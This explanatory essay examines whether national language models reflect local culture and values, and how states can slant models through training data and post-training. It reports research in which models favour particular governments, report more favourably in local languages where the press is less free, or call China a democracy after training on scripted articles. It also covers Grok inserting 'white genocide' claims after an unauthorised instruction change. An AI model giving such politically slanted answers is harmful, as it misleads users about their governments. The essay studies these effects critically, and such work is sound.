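South Korea eliminated Naver Cloud from its national competition because of where one component came from, not because of its model's answers. A government that certifies origin this way may still hope that a model built at home will answer as its citizens would. Canadian radio rules give some reason to doubt this, since they count "Southern Man", a song about the American South, as Canadian. Researchers have now tested directly whether it is true of language models.

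### Facts, manners and values

A model that lists Korea's traditional holidays can reproduce facts about the culture, and one that uses the right form of address in a letter to a grandmother follows its manners. A model endorses a value only if its advice regularly favours that value, for example by telling grown sons to put a mother's care ahead of a job abroad.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, just as an anthropologist may know a village's customs better than most villagers do yet share few of their beliefs.

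To measure a model's values, researchers need to ask questions that have no correct answer, without telling the model whose views to give. If they tell it to answer as a Korean would, the test measures how well it can predict Koreans' views, which is a form of knowledge. Exam questions also measure knowledge, while native speakers' ratings of a model's letters and stories measure manners as well as grammar.

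### Home models against GPT-4o

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. Most came from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. In one, the models had to pick which of four days was not a major holiday under Korea's Joseon dynasty.

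| Language | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (from Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% |

Qwen2 was the only home model to beat GPT-4o, an American model from 2024. Its lead was narrow. The percentages are consistent with a difference of four answers on a set of 109 questions. The Chinese questions also came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba had already used to show how good Qwen2 was at Chinese.

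The large gaps in Thai and Norwegian are partly due to model size. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 have 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is almost certainly many times larger. A fairer comparison is with Llama3-8B, the American model that both teams adapted. It scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian, slightly better than the adapted models, so the adaptation added no knowledge that these exams measured. In Korean, a model of the same size from the Korean company LG scored 44.8%, compared with 37.9% for Llama3-8B, but GPT-4o still scored almost twice as high as LG's model.

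Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. In one prompt, a business traveller asks how to avoid offending people in Thailand, where some parts of the body are sacred and others unclean. GPT-4o scored higher than the home model for fit with local norms in Korean (4.8 to 4.3), Thai (4.0 to 3.0), Norwegian (5.0 to 1.8) and even Chinese (4.2 to 3.8).

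On one Korean task, continuing a passage from a well-known novel, the home model HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3. But the 15 raters were split across six languages, so each language had only two or three. With three raters, a gap of that size amounts to one person giving one extra point. The Norwegian gap is too large to dismiss for this reason.

The models are also old. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a later comparison that includes national models, tested a 236-billion-parameter version of LG's model, about 30 times the size of the one Chae and colleagues used, and India's Sarvam, with 105 billion parameters. Larger models usually know more, so the gaps from 2025 are a poor guide to the present ones. But foreign models have improved too, so a comparison with GPT-4o no longer shows what a user gives up by choosing a national model.

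### Questions that don't name the country

Exam questions usually mention the country they are about, but people talking to a chatbot usually don't. Someone in Lisbon who asks when the republican revolution took place means the Portuguese one. A model trained on far more text from Brazil than from Portugal may give the date of Brazil's instead.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, built a test from 327 student-written questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. They ran it twice, the second time with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

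| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B, tuned for Portugal | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 70B, the model it was built from | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google | 35.8% | 77.7% |

Without the instruction naming the culture, Gervásio, the Portuguese model, came first. This is some of the best evidence that local tuning helps, because Gervásio and Llama are the same size and differ mainly in the tuning. But with the instruction, Gervásio fell slightly behind Llama. The tuning seems to have changed which country the model assumed, without adding much to what it knew about Portugal. A company or ministry can get most of the benefit by adding one line to a foreign model's standing instructions.

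Gervásio beat Gemini by only 13 questions, and the test probably favored Gervásio a little. Branco and colleagues asked the students to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong, and some of the researchers had also helped build Gervásio.

The user's language helps too. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares about 80 models, including Poland's Bielik and the Emirati Jais-2. Models were generally more proficient in English, but nearly all had an advantage in cultural knowledge when questioned in the local language. A foreign model can therefore draw on more of its knowledge of Poland when a Pole writes to it in Polish.

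### From a survey question to a distance

To measure a model's values, researchers often use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 90 countries about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. They ask the model the same questions many times and compare its answers with those people in a given country gave.

One statement in the survey is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Suppose that a population and a model respond as follows (the numbers are invented):

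| | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 30% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Model, asked 100 times | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The usual measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the population's. The calculation uses running totals across each row from the left, which are 30, 70, 85 and 95 for the population and 10, 40, 70 and 90 for the model. The gaps between them are 20, 30, 15 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 70, or 0.7 steps. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps, so the normalised distance is 0.7 / 4 = 0.175. A score of 0 means the two sets of answers match exactly.

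An advantage of the measure is that it penalizes a move from "agree strongly" to "agree" less than a move to "disagree". But it can also give a good score to a model that never varies its answer. A model that answered "agree" all 100 times would score 0.2, almost as good as 0.175.

A full comparison repeats the calculation for many questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 questions in 13 countries.

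Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, applied the measure to an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, telling each to answer as one of 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. No model came closest to the people of its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese people, with a distance of 0.436. It was the smallest of the three, but that doesn't explain why it did worse on China than on Poland or the United States.

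Because the models were playing a part, this result concerns what they know about people's values. Other evidence suggests that models know a fair amount about those values, whichever country the models come from. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similar 43 countries are in three models' internal representations with how similar the countries' survey answers are. The correlation was 0.34 for Meta's Llama, 0.28 for Google's Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Geographic distance alone gave 0.25.

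Czolgowski and Iyasele also show that a developer can change such scores with little training. They cut the Polish model's distance by 16.8% using fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one processor. The model represented older Americans worst before the training and older Chinese people worst afterwards. A foreign company could do this as easily as a domestic one, and would have to check for the same side effects.

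Even a perfect match with a survey might not mean much for everyday advice. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in general questionnaires about values and answered questions about concrete situations that they considered important in their own culture. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a situation, and these priorities could reverse between topics. For example, someone may agree strongly that children must care for their parents but still advise a friend to take a job abroad.

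### How easily the answers change

People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that included such reversed statements. Agreement with the two kinds of statement was positively correlated in the models (0.61 to 0.81), whereas in people the correlation was strongly negative (-0.69 to -0.82). The models tended to agree in general, and a researcher who used only statements worded in one direction could mistake this tendency for a conviction.

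The order of the answers also affects which one a model picks. In an experiment described in the same review, GPT-4 picked the option in one particular position up to 92% of the time. Another team compared models' questionnaire answers with their free responses to everyday situations and found almost no relation, with a median correlation of about 0.04.

Another problem is that one popular questionnaire's formula for each score contains a constant that the researcher chooses (*Calibrated to Whom?*, 2026). Changing the constant moves all the model's scores up or down, and can change which country the model seems to resemble.

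Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to find out which results hold despite changes like these. It has 224 short scenarios, one for each combination of seven themes, four roles and eight values. In each scenario, the model chooses between two legitimate courses of action, one more religious or obedient and the other more secular or independent. Depending on the role, the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges what another person did. They tested 20 models, running each scenario at least 30 times, and also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation.

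The models' scores depended heavily on their role. On average, they made the secular or independent choice 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% of the time when judging someone else. Scores varied almost as much by theme, with 55% for science and 76% for family. If a regulator certified a model as "60% traditional", that figure would therefore depend as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

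Rankings were steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for secular and independent choices in every role. But the Russian model T-Lite, in the middle of the table, ranged from 4th to 19th depending on the role. A test like this can't reliably rank two ordinary models, though it can identify an unusual one.

Translation into Russian changed scores by only three or four points on average, and the size of the change didn't depend on where the developer was based. In an earlier study that used short questions about attitudes, the same group found that changing the language often mattered more than changing the model. The results may differ because concrete scenarios get more consistent answers than attitude questions do.

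GYROval has two important weaknesses. No people have answered its scenarios, so nobody can say which score would be typically Russian or American. It also lists the options in a fixed order, with the secular or independent one usually second, so any model that tends to pick the second option will look more secular than it is.

### Whether a developer's country predicts a model's judgements

The best-known evidence that a model's origin matters comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than to answer questionnaires. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable each of its descriptions was, from very negative to very positive.

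Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Part of this difference comes from the language, because the same model gave different ratings in different languages.

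Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's. A buyer who knows only that a model is American therefore can't predict well whether it will be closer to Gemini or to Grok.

The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2026. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people use these models. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the study didn't try to establish what caused the differences.

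*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) looked for a cause by comparing seven models before and after post-training, using stories about two countries in conflict. In one, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace and is shot down. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and kept only the stories for which the two answers tended to be consistent.

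Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China. Afterwards, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region, but seven coin flips would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, while the other three Chinese models finished close to neutral or slightly against it. France's Mistral favoured France only when asked in French, and its result is less certain because it often avoided answering directly.

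All seven models were small, and a forced choice may miss preferences that a model had before post-training. Still, the Qwen result is a problem for origin tests like South Korea's, because the science ministry's rule was strictest about pre-training and Qwen's preference for China appeared after that stage. A Korean team could train a model from scratch in Seoul and then use a foreign model to grade its answers during post-training, much as the Swiss team did with Apertus.

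On everyday values, origin seems to predict even less. Averaged over the four roles, GYROval's published scores range from about 55% secular or independent choices for Sonar Pro to about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both American models. All the Russian and Chinese models fall between them. Russia's YandexGPT, at about 67%, was less traditional on this test than OpenAI's GPT-5, at 58%.

These findings are compatible if the developer's country matters mainly for political answers. Governments and companies care how a model describes Taiwan or a dissident, so developers work on those answers. Developers have less reason to adjust the model's advice to a daughter about her father's nursing home, which depends more on training text and post-training methods that developers everywhere share. China's rules on forbidden political content fit this explanation. If the explanation is right, those rules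 affect the model's answers more than the engineers' nationality does.

The prediction that certifying a model's origin does not guarantee its content holds up well for knowledge and everyday values, but less well for politics. Even for politics, a buyer would learn more from reading 50 of the model's answers than from its certificate.

### Where home models may do better

Defenders of national models can argue that general tests don't measure the work these models are built for. This argument is most convincing for languages and dialects with little text online. In Chae and colleagues' ratings, Thai speakers gave Llama3-8B 1.0 out of 5 for fluency and gave Typhoon, the Thai model built on it, 3.0. The adaptation made the model far more usable in Thai even though its exam score did not improve. But adaptation doesn't always help, and the Swedish model scored 1.3 for fluency in Norwegian,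 against 2.6 for Llama3-8B.

Buyl and colleagues also see a case for home-grown models for languages with few speakers, because users would otherwise depend on the views of one or two foreign companies. A local developer can draw on speakers whom a large company might never reach. In Masakhane, an African research network with more than 1,000 participants from 30 countries, local communities manage the research, according to Communications of the ACM.

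National models may also have an advantage in knowing national law. A Norwegian developer has good reason to notice when Norway's rules on rental deposits change, while a company in San Francisco may not. *MSQA* (2026), a test of local knowledge in many languages, finds that ordinary web search doesn't consistently fill the gaps, and recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language. But a foreign company could connect its model to the same official sources, so the advantage may belong to whoever maintains them. Evidence from actual legal questions would be more useful than another test of knowledge about holidays.

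A national model can earn local trust without giving different answers from a foreign one. A patient in Oslo may prefer a model whose operator is subject to Norwegian courts and keeps records in Norway, even if an American model would give the same advice. A certificate of origin can support this trust by showing who is responsible when something goes wrong.

A government that also wants the answers to fit its culture has to examine them in use. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, go further, arguing that cultural alignment belongs to particular conversations, not to a model as a whole. They recommend gathering feedback from varied groups of users and closely observing real conversations. They doubt that a model's culture can be certified, although all three work at AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION and has good reason to want such a certificate.

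## State control of broadcasters and of models

A government that can check a model's answers for cultural fit can also check whether they suit the government. Public broadcasters have long faced the same risk of political control. States founded them to carry the nation's language, news and drama, and some became mouthpieces for the ruling party. Economists use the term "media capture" when a government controls what the media report without formally censoring them.

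### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models media capture as a purchase. In the model, a government has done something that would lose it the next election, and every news outlet has proof. The government offers each outlet a reward to keep quiet, such as cash, a contract or a law that helps the owner's other businesses. An outlet accepts if the reward is worth more than the extra audience it would get by publishing.

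Suppose that the story would earn an outlet $10 million if no other outlet published it, and that staying in office is worth $100 million to the government. The government has to pay each outlet $10 million to stay silent, even though each would earn only $1 million if ten published, because an outlet that refuses while the others accept has the story to itself. Silencing five outlets would cost $50 million, which is worth it to the government, but silencing eleven would cost $110 million, more than it gains by staying in office.

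In general, the government buys silence when n × τ × a is less than r, where n is the number of outlets, τ is what the government spends to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit, a is what the story is worth to a single publisher, and r is the value of staying in office. If payments have to be secret and indirect, τ might be 4, and the government in the example can afford to silence only two outlets. If it can promote a friendly director instead, τ might be 0.5, and it can afford to silence almost 20.

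Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the cheapest to capture, unless their structure guarantees their independence, as the BBC's does. They expect private outlets with many shareholders to be the most expensive. They cite records from Peru in the 1990s that support the idea that the media's silence is expensive to buy. The intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept careful accounts of his bribes, and those to the media were about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians.

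The model assumes that one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter. In practice, many people watch only one channel, so a government can benefit even if it captures only some of the media.

### How Fidesz captured Hungary's public media

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and passed a new media law that year. The law required public media to be independent and balanced. Nemeth (2024), in *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, finds that the law's rules on the public broadcaster and the regulator complied with European law, but that neither body was independent in practice.

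Fidesz first took control of Hungarian broadcasting through appointments. Members of the Media Council, which oversees broadcasting, need a two-thirds vote in parliament. This rule normally forces parties to agree on candidates, but Fidesz had enough votes alone and filled all five seats. The nine-year terms, meant to protect members from political pressure, kept its choices in place. The council nominated the head of the public broadcaster. After the 2010 election, the public media dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other staff in several rounds.

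Hungary's parliament set the public media's budget every year, so managers depended on the governing majority. According to Nemeth, the budget rose from 126 billion forints in 2023 to 142 billion in 2024, when the country held municipal and European elections.

The government extended this control to private media through licences and advertising. A Hungarian monitoring group found that stations serving Fidesz's interests won 75% of media tenders between 2018 and 2021. State advertising supplied up to 75–80% of some pro-government outlets' revenue. In Besley and Prat's terms, this makes τ very low, because the payments are legal and taxpayers fund them. DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026) reports that business owners close to Orbán gave more than 476 outlets to a single foundation in 2018. The government declared the deal strategically important, which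 prevented any investigation.

Before Hungary's April 2026 election, observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, measured news coverage on the public channel M1. Their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that the government got about 43% of the airtime and Fidesz another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. The opposition party Tisza got 29%, mostly in a negative tone.

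The courts did not correct the bias. Panels of the supreme court found some of the coverage unbalanced, but the Constitutional Court annulled their decisions, and did so again when the panels reached the same conclusion for new reasons. The largest fine for biased coverage was under 2 million forints, or about €5,200, and the supreme court cut it to a sixth.

The outlets the government didn't control held up better than the legal safeguards. ODIHR judged the coverage on two private channels, RTL and ATV, to be balanced overall. Tisza won by a landslide, so media capture didn't make Fidesz unbeatable, although Fidesz had won three elections under the same media law.

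### Why the BBC has been harder to capture

| | Hungary's public media, 2010–2026 | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The ruling party filled every seat on the body that oversaw the broadcaster | Ministers choose the chair and four others on a board of 14, and the board appoints the rest |
| Money | A yearly vote in parliament | A licence fee that households pay, at a level ministers usually set for several years |
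| Legal basis | A media law that the ruling party wrote alone | A royal charter that usually lasts about ten years |
| Advertising | Includes state advertising | None on its services in Britain |

The BBC's safeguards are weaker than they look. Ministers control the level of the licence fee, and in 2015 they made the BBC take on the cost of free licences for people over 75. They can also change the BBC's structure when its charter is renewed, and the current charter ends in December 2027. In 2023 the BBC's chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after failing to disclose fully his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had chosen him.

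Ministers can't easily replace most of the BBC's board, and no British government has purged its newsroom as Fidesz did in Hungary. The board's power to choose most of its own members has probably protected the BBC's independence more than its funding, which governments have repeatedly squeezed. Custom also protects it, because a British party with a large majority could rewrite the rules but would expect political damage.

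Hungary's new government, under Péter Magyar, is trying to build similar protection. On 7 July 2026, M1 suspended its news and showed a black screen with an apology that began "Public media should not lie." *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) describes a new law that provides for a charter modelled on the BBC's framework and a nine-member board to monitor independence and finances. Governing parties, opposition parties and media organisations each nominate three members, so the government needs at least two votes from members nominated by others. The bill also proposed three-year budgets from 2028, tied to the number of households and to inflation, according to Daily News Hungary.

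However, the new law ended the terms of the old regulators and directors early, and a later majority could use the same method against their successors. International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) welcomes the law but notes that Parliament passed it 11 days after receiving the bill, without public consultation. CPJ's *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) warns against simply replacing one party's control with another's. In November, Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) reported plans for up to 160 job cuts and described the reform as centralising control while writing independence into law.

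### State media in training data

A state can influence a language model without owning it or giving its developer any orders. State media put huge amounts of text online, usually free to read, and developers collect it with other online text as training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this route in six studies, five of them about China.

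About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, contain passages that match articles the Chinese authorities scripted or selected. These documents make up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents and are about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. The search used about 730,000 scripted or selected articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

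Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized text from state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the models were trained on the articles or copies of them.

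The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on more Chinese documents to test whether such text changes a model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called China a democratic country.

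The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing the original language of each. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and showed no clear preference on questions that weren't about China. The gap also appeared with questions from real users.

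The last study covered 37 countries, such as Hungary, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on models from 2026 with 38 countries and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and this difference. Newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases.

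This evidence has limits. A gap between answers in two languages doesn't show which answer is more accurate, since English text may be unfairly hostile to some governments. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways, and a language model judged most of the comparisons. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of causation, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

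### Deliberate tuning and inherited slant

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are more favorable to the Communist Party in Chinese than in English. This slant probably came from the text they were trained on, since neither company had an obvious reason to add it. A Chinese developer does have a reason to tune its model's political answers, because they have to pass a government test.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can help separate the two causes. Inherited slant should be strongest in the language of the censored text, while a developer can tune a model in every language. Messing compared nine current models by pairing their answers to the same questions and having a language model choose the answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked as the most favourable in both Chinese and English, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process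 people's democracy". These results suggest tuning but don't prove it, because a model trained on a lot of Chinese text may carry that text's slant into English.

Testing a model before and after post-training gives clearer evidence. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 showed a strong preference for China only after post-training. The model had already been trained on its Chinese web text by then, so that text alone can't explain the change. This still doesn't prove political intent, because a developer can introduce a slant by accident when choosing examples of good answers.

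Russian models are harder to judge. Those in GYROval were unremarkable, but a model could score in the middle on everyday choices and still repeat the Kremlin's position on Crimea. There is better evidence about the text such models learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state-media articles, finds that Russia's English-language outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. English training data could therefore contain the Russian state's view on many more subjects than the Ukrainian state's.

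Censorship also shapes a model by keeping text out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model from the Latvian company Tilde, gives the example of Russia's laws against "LGBT propaganda". Because people in Russia risk punishment for disagreeing with the government on this subject, Russian web pages make the government's view look more widely shared than it is. Tilde therefore filtered Russian text by topic as well as by source.

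Small languages are especially exposed to state media, which make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. Governments often justify national models by pointing to languages with little text online, but where the state controls the press, adding local text can also add official opinion. A team acting in good faith could therefore build a model that reproduces the government's views.

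The slant a model inherits from its training data can also outlast the government that caused it. M1 got new managers within days, but years of articles from Hungary's pro-government media may remain online and in training datasets. Anyone now building a Hungarian model has to decide what to do with those articles.

### Why a model may be easier or harder to capture

Controlling a broadcaster's coverage takes many people, and some of them disclose what they saw. At Hungary's public media, editors told reporters which words to use, and ministry press officers told them which parts of a story to leave out. The public learned about this from leaked emails, staff interviews and a 2019 recording of an editor telling colleagues that the institution didn't support the opposition. A few engineers could impose similar restrictions on a chatbot, and these would apply to every conversation at once.

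Bias in a chatbot is also harder to detect. ODIHR's observers could watch M1 and count the minutes because everyone received the same programme. Conversations with a chatbot are private. Two people who ask about the same minister may get different answers, and neither can tell whether the model was more critical last month.

People notice clumsy changes to a model. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. A change that made answers about the government's budget slightly more favourable would have attracted much less attention.

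In other ways, a model is easier to check than a broadcaster. An outsider can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which isn't possible with a newsreader. If an update raised the share of answers favourable to the government from 50% to 60%, a tester with about 400 answers from each version would usually detect the difference. But the tester needs the old version, which a company can withdraw without warning. Open weights solve this problem because a newspaper or university can keep a copy that the government can't alter.

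Rival models also make capture harder, for the reason Besley and Prat give. If one chatbot won't discuss a scandal, its competitors can win users by discussing it, but only if users notice the omission and the government can't block the competitors. Competition also doesn't correct slant that models inherit from shared training data. All the current models Messing tested were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, because competing developers draw on much of the same web. Models trained on the same articles therefore protect readers less than an equal number of newspapers with separate reporters.

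### Safeguards for national models

A published statement of values, such as the AI charter for Switzerland's Apertus or OpenAI's Model Spec, is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Outsiders can test a model against it, but someone still has to enforce it. Hungary's public media had a code that required balance and independence from political parties, but the Media Council acted on only one of the 12 complaints it examined in the first seven months of 2024.

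A log of changes would help testers know when to retest a model. After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing the chatbot's standing instructions, so outsiders can compare versions. Post-training is harder to log usefully, because the developer would also have to publish the example answers and name any models that graded the results.

Tilde's developers have documented their filtering of training data, a choice that many others make privately. One reason they give is that the Latvian media regulator decided to restrict sites linked to Russian state-controlled media. A critic who thinks a regulator's judgement should not influence what a model learns can see enough of the method to argue the point. The same technique could remove an opposition newspaper's archive, and without documentation nobody outside the project would know.

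Apertus, PLLuM and SEA-LION all publish weights, which protects people who run their own copies. But most citizens will use whatever version a government puts in its app, and the operator can add instructions and filters that aren't visible in the published weights. A government that wants outsiders to trust its chatbot would also have to let them test the live service.

An independent board could review changes before they reach the public. The Hungarian design, in which no group holds a majority, would be a reasonable starting point, but the board would also need engineers and a budget that the ministry couldn't cut. Some existing projects are closer to this than others. Universities run Apertus with public money, so a minister would have to go through them to change it. Poland's digital ministry owns PLLuM, which gives the government of the day much more direct power. The assistant in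 the state's app is designed to avoid opinions, which limits that power by leaving the government less to control.

Having several suppliers helps only if they don't depend on the same official. South Korea is supporting more than one team, but a single ministry decides which survive. A team that could be eliminated next year has a reason to avoid offending the ministry, even if nobody asks it to. Japan's Digital Agency plans to buy from more than one developer, and those that also sell to private customers should find it easier to refuse a political request.

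The broadcasters' record suggests relying most on copies and competitors that a government doesn't control. In Hungary, formal rules failed once one party had enough power to appoint the people who applied them, while some independent outlets kept reporting. Boards and charters are still worth having, as the BBC shows, but they depend more on politicians' restraint than independent copies and competitors do.

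### What an elected government can claim

Defenders of national models can argue that a parliament has a better claim than a foreign company such as OpenAI to choose the defaults of a chatbot that citizens pay for. Hungarians did not elect the employees in San Francisco who decide how ChatGPT advises them about marriage or describes their country's history. Elected governments already set school curricula and the duties of public broadcasters.

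This is a strong argument for public services, but winning an election does not settle the matter. Fidesz had an elected two-thirds majority when it took over the public media. In Besley and Prat's model, media capture makes it harder for voters to identify and remove bad politicians, so a government that controls the news weakens the elections that give it authority. State control of a chatbot that many voters consult about politics could have the same effect.

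A government's appeal to sovereignty doesn't show whether it is protecting culture or tightening its control. Hungary's previous government used its Sovereignty Protection Office to harass independent media by calling them threats to the nation, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). The new parliament abolished the office in June 2026. Yew and colleagues cite a similar warning about technology, that governments may use the language of digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control.

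A better test is whether citizens can find out what the government asked of a model, challenge it before someone independent, and undo it after an election. China publishes its standard for chatbots, but its citizens can't vote out the officials who apply it. The American rules on "woke" AI are public too, and a later president can repeal them. If an Emirati version of ChatGPT followed the monarchy's line by private agreement, the arrangement would fail all three parts.

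Reversal can be hard with a model. A new government can delete an instruction in minutes, but removing what the model learned from years of slanted text may require retraining it. Poland's PLLuM does fairly well on the other two parts, since its weights are public and the ministry has given parliament figures on the assistant's performance. But members of parliament who doubt those figures need someone outside the ministry to run the tests.

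## What national tuning does for people who disagree within a country

Even a national model that no government has captured must answer questions on which citizens disagree. If 60% of a country thinks a grown son owes his parents money, a model that always answers with the majority view gives the other 40% advice they reject. Pluralistic alignment treats this disagreement as something a model should handle well rather than average away as noise.

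### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. Each would lead to a different reply if a son asked whether to turn down a job abroad to look after his mother.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers. The Overton window is a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The son would read the case for going, the case for staying and perhaps a compromise, such as going for a year. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or if large parts of the population agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and if they are too generous, the model gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

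Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a chosen point of view, such as Confucian ethics or the son's own priorities. Someone has to decide which points of view to allow, and a broad label such as "Korean" invites stereotypes.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 70% of Koreans would tell the son to stay, the model would tell him to stay 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll but odd for advice, because two sons with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

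Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence that standard post-training makes a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less well. The usual methods fit a model to an average preference, so a national developer who uses them with local raters may only replace a foreign average with a domestic one.

Later research has concentrated on steering and on matching populations. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed work up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views defined success. Only four dealt with showing the range of reasonable views, and none of the four compared countries or groups within a country. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one attempt to show this range by training a single small model to give several perspectives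 by itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

Modular Pluralism can also imitate a population by weighting its community models, for example by the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that this works only if each model represents its community accurately, which is hard to test.

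A model can match a country's overall preferences while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the national total of 50%, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### An example with 200 people

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, have 100 people each. In Northland, 60 people think the son should stay and 40 think he should go. In Southland, the numbers are reversed.

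| What the model does | People who get advice they agree with |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 100 of 200 |
| Gives each answer as often as people in the user's country do | About 104 |
| Gives each country its majority's answer | 120 |
| Follows each user's own view | Up to 200 |

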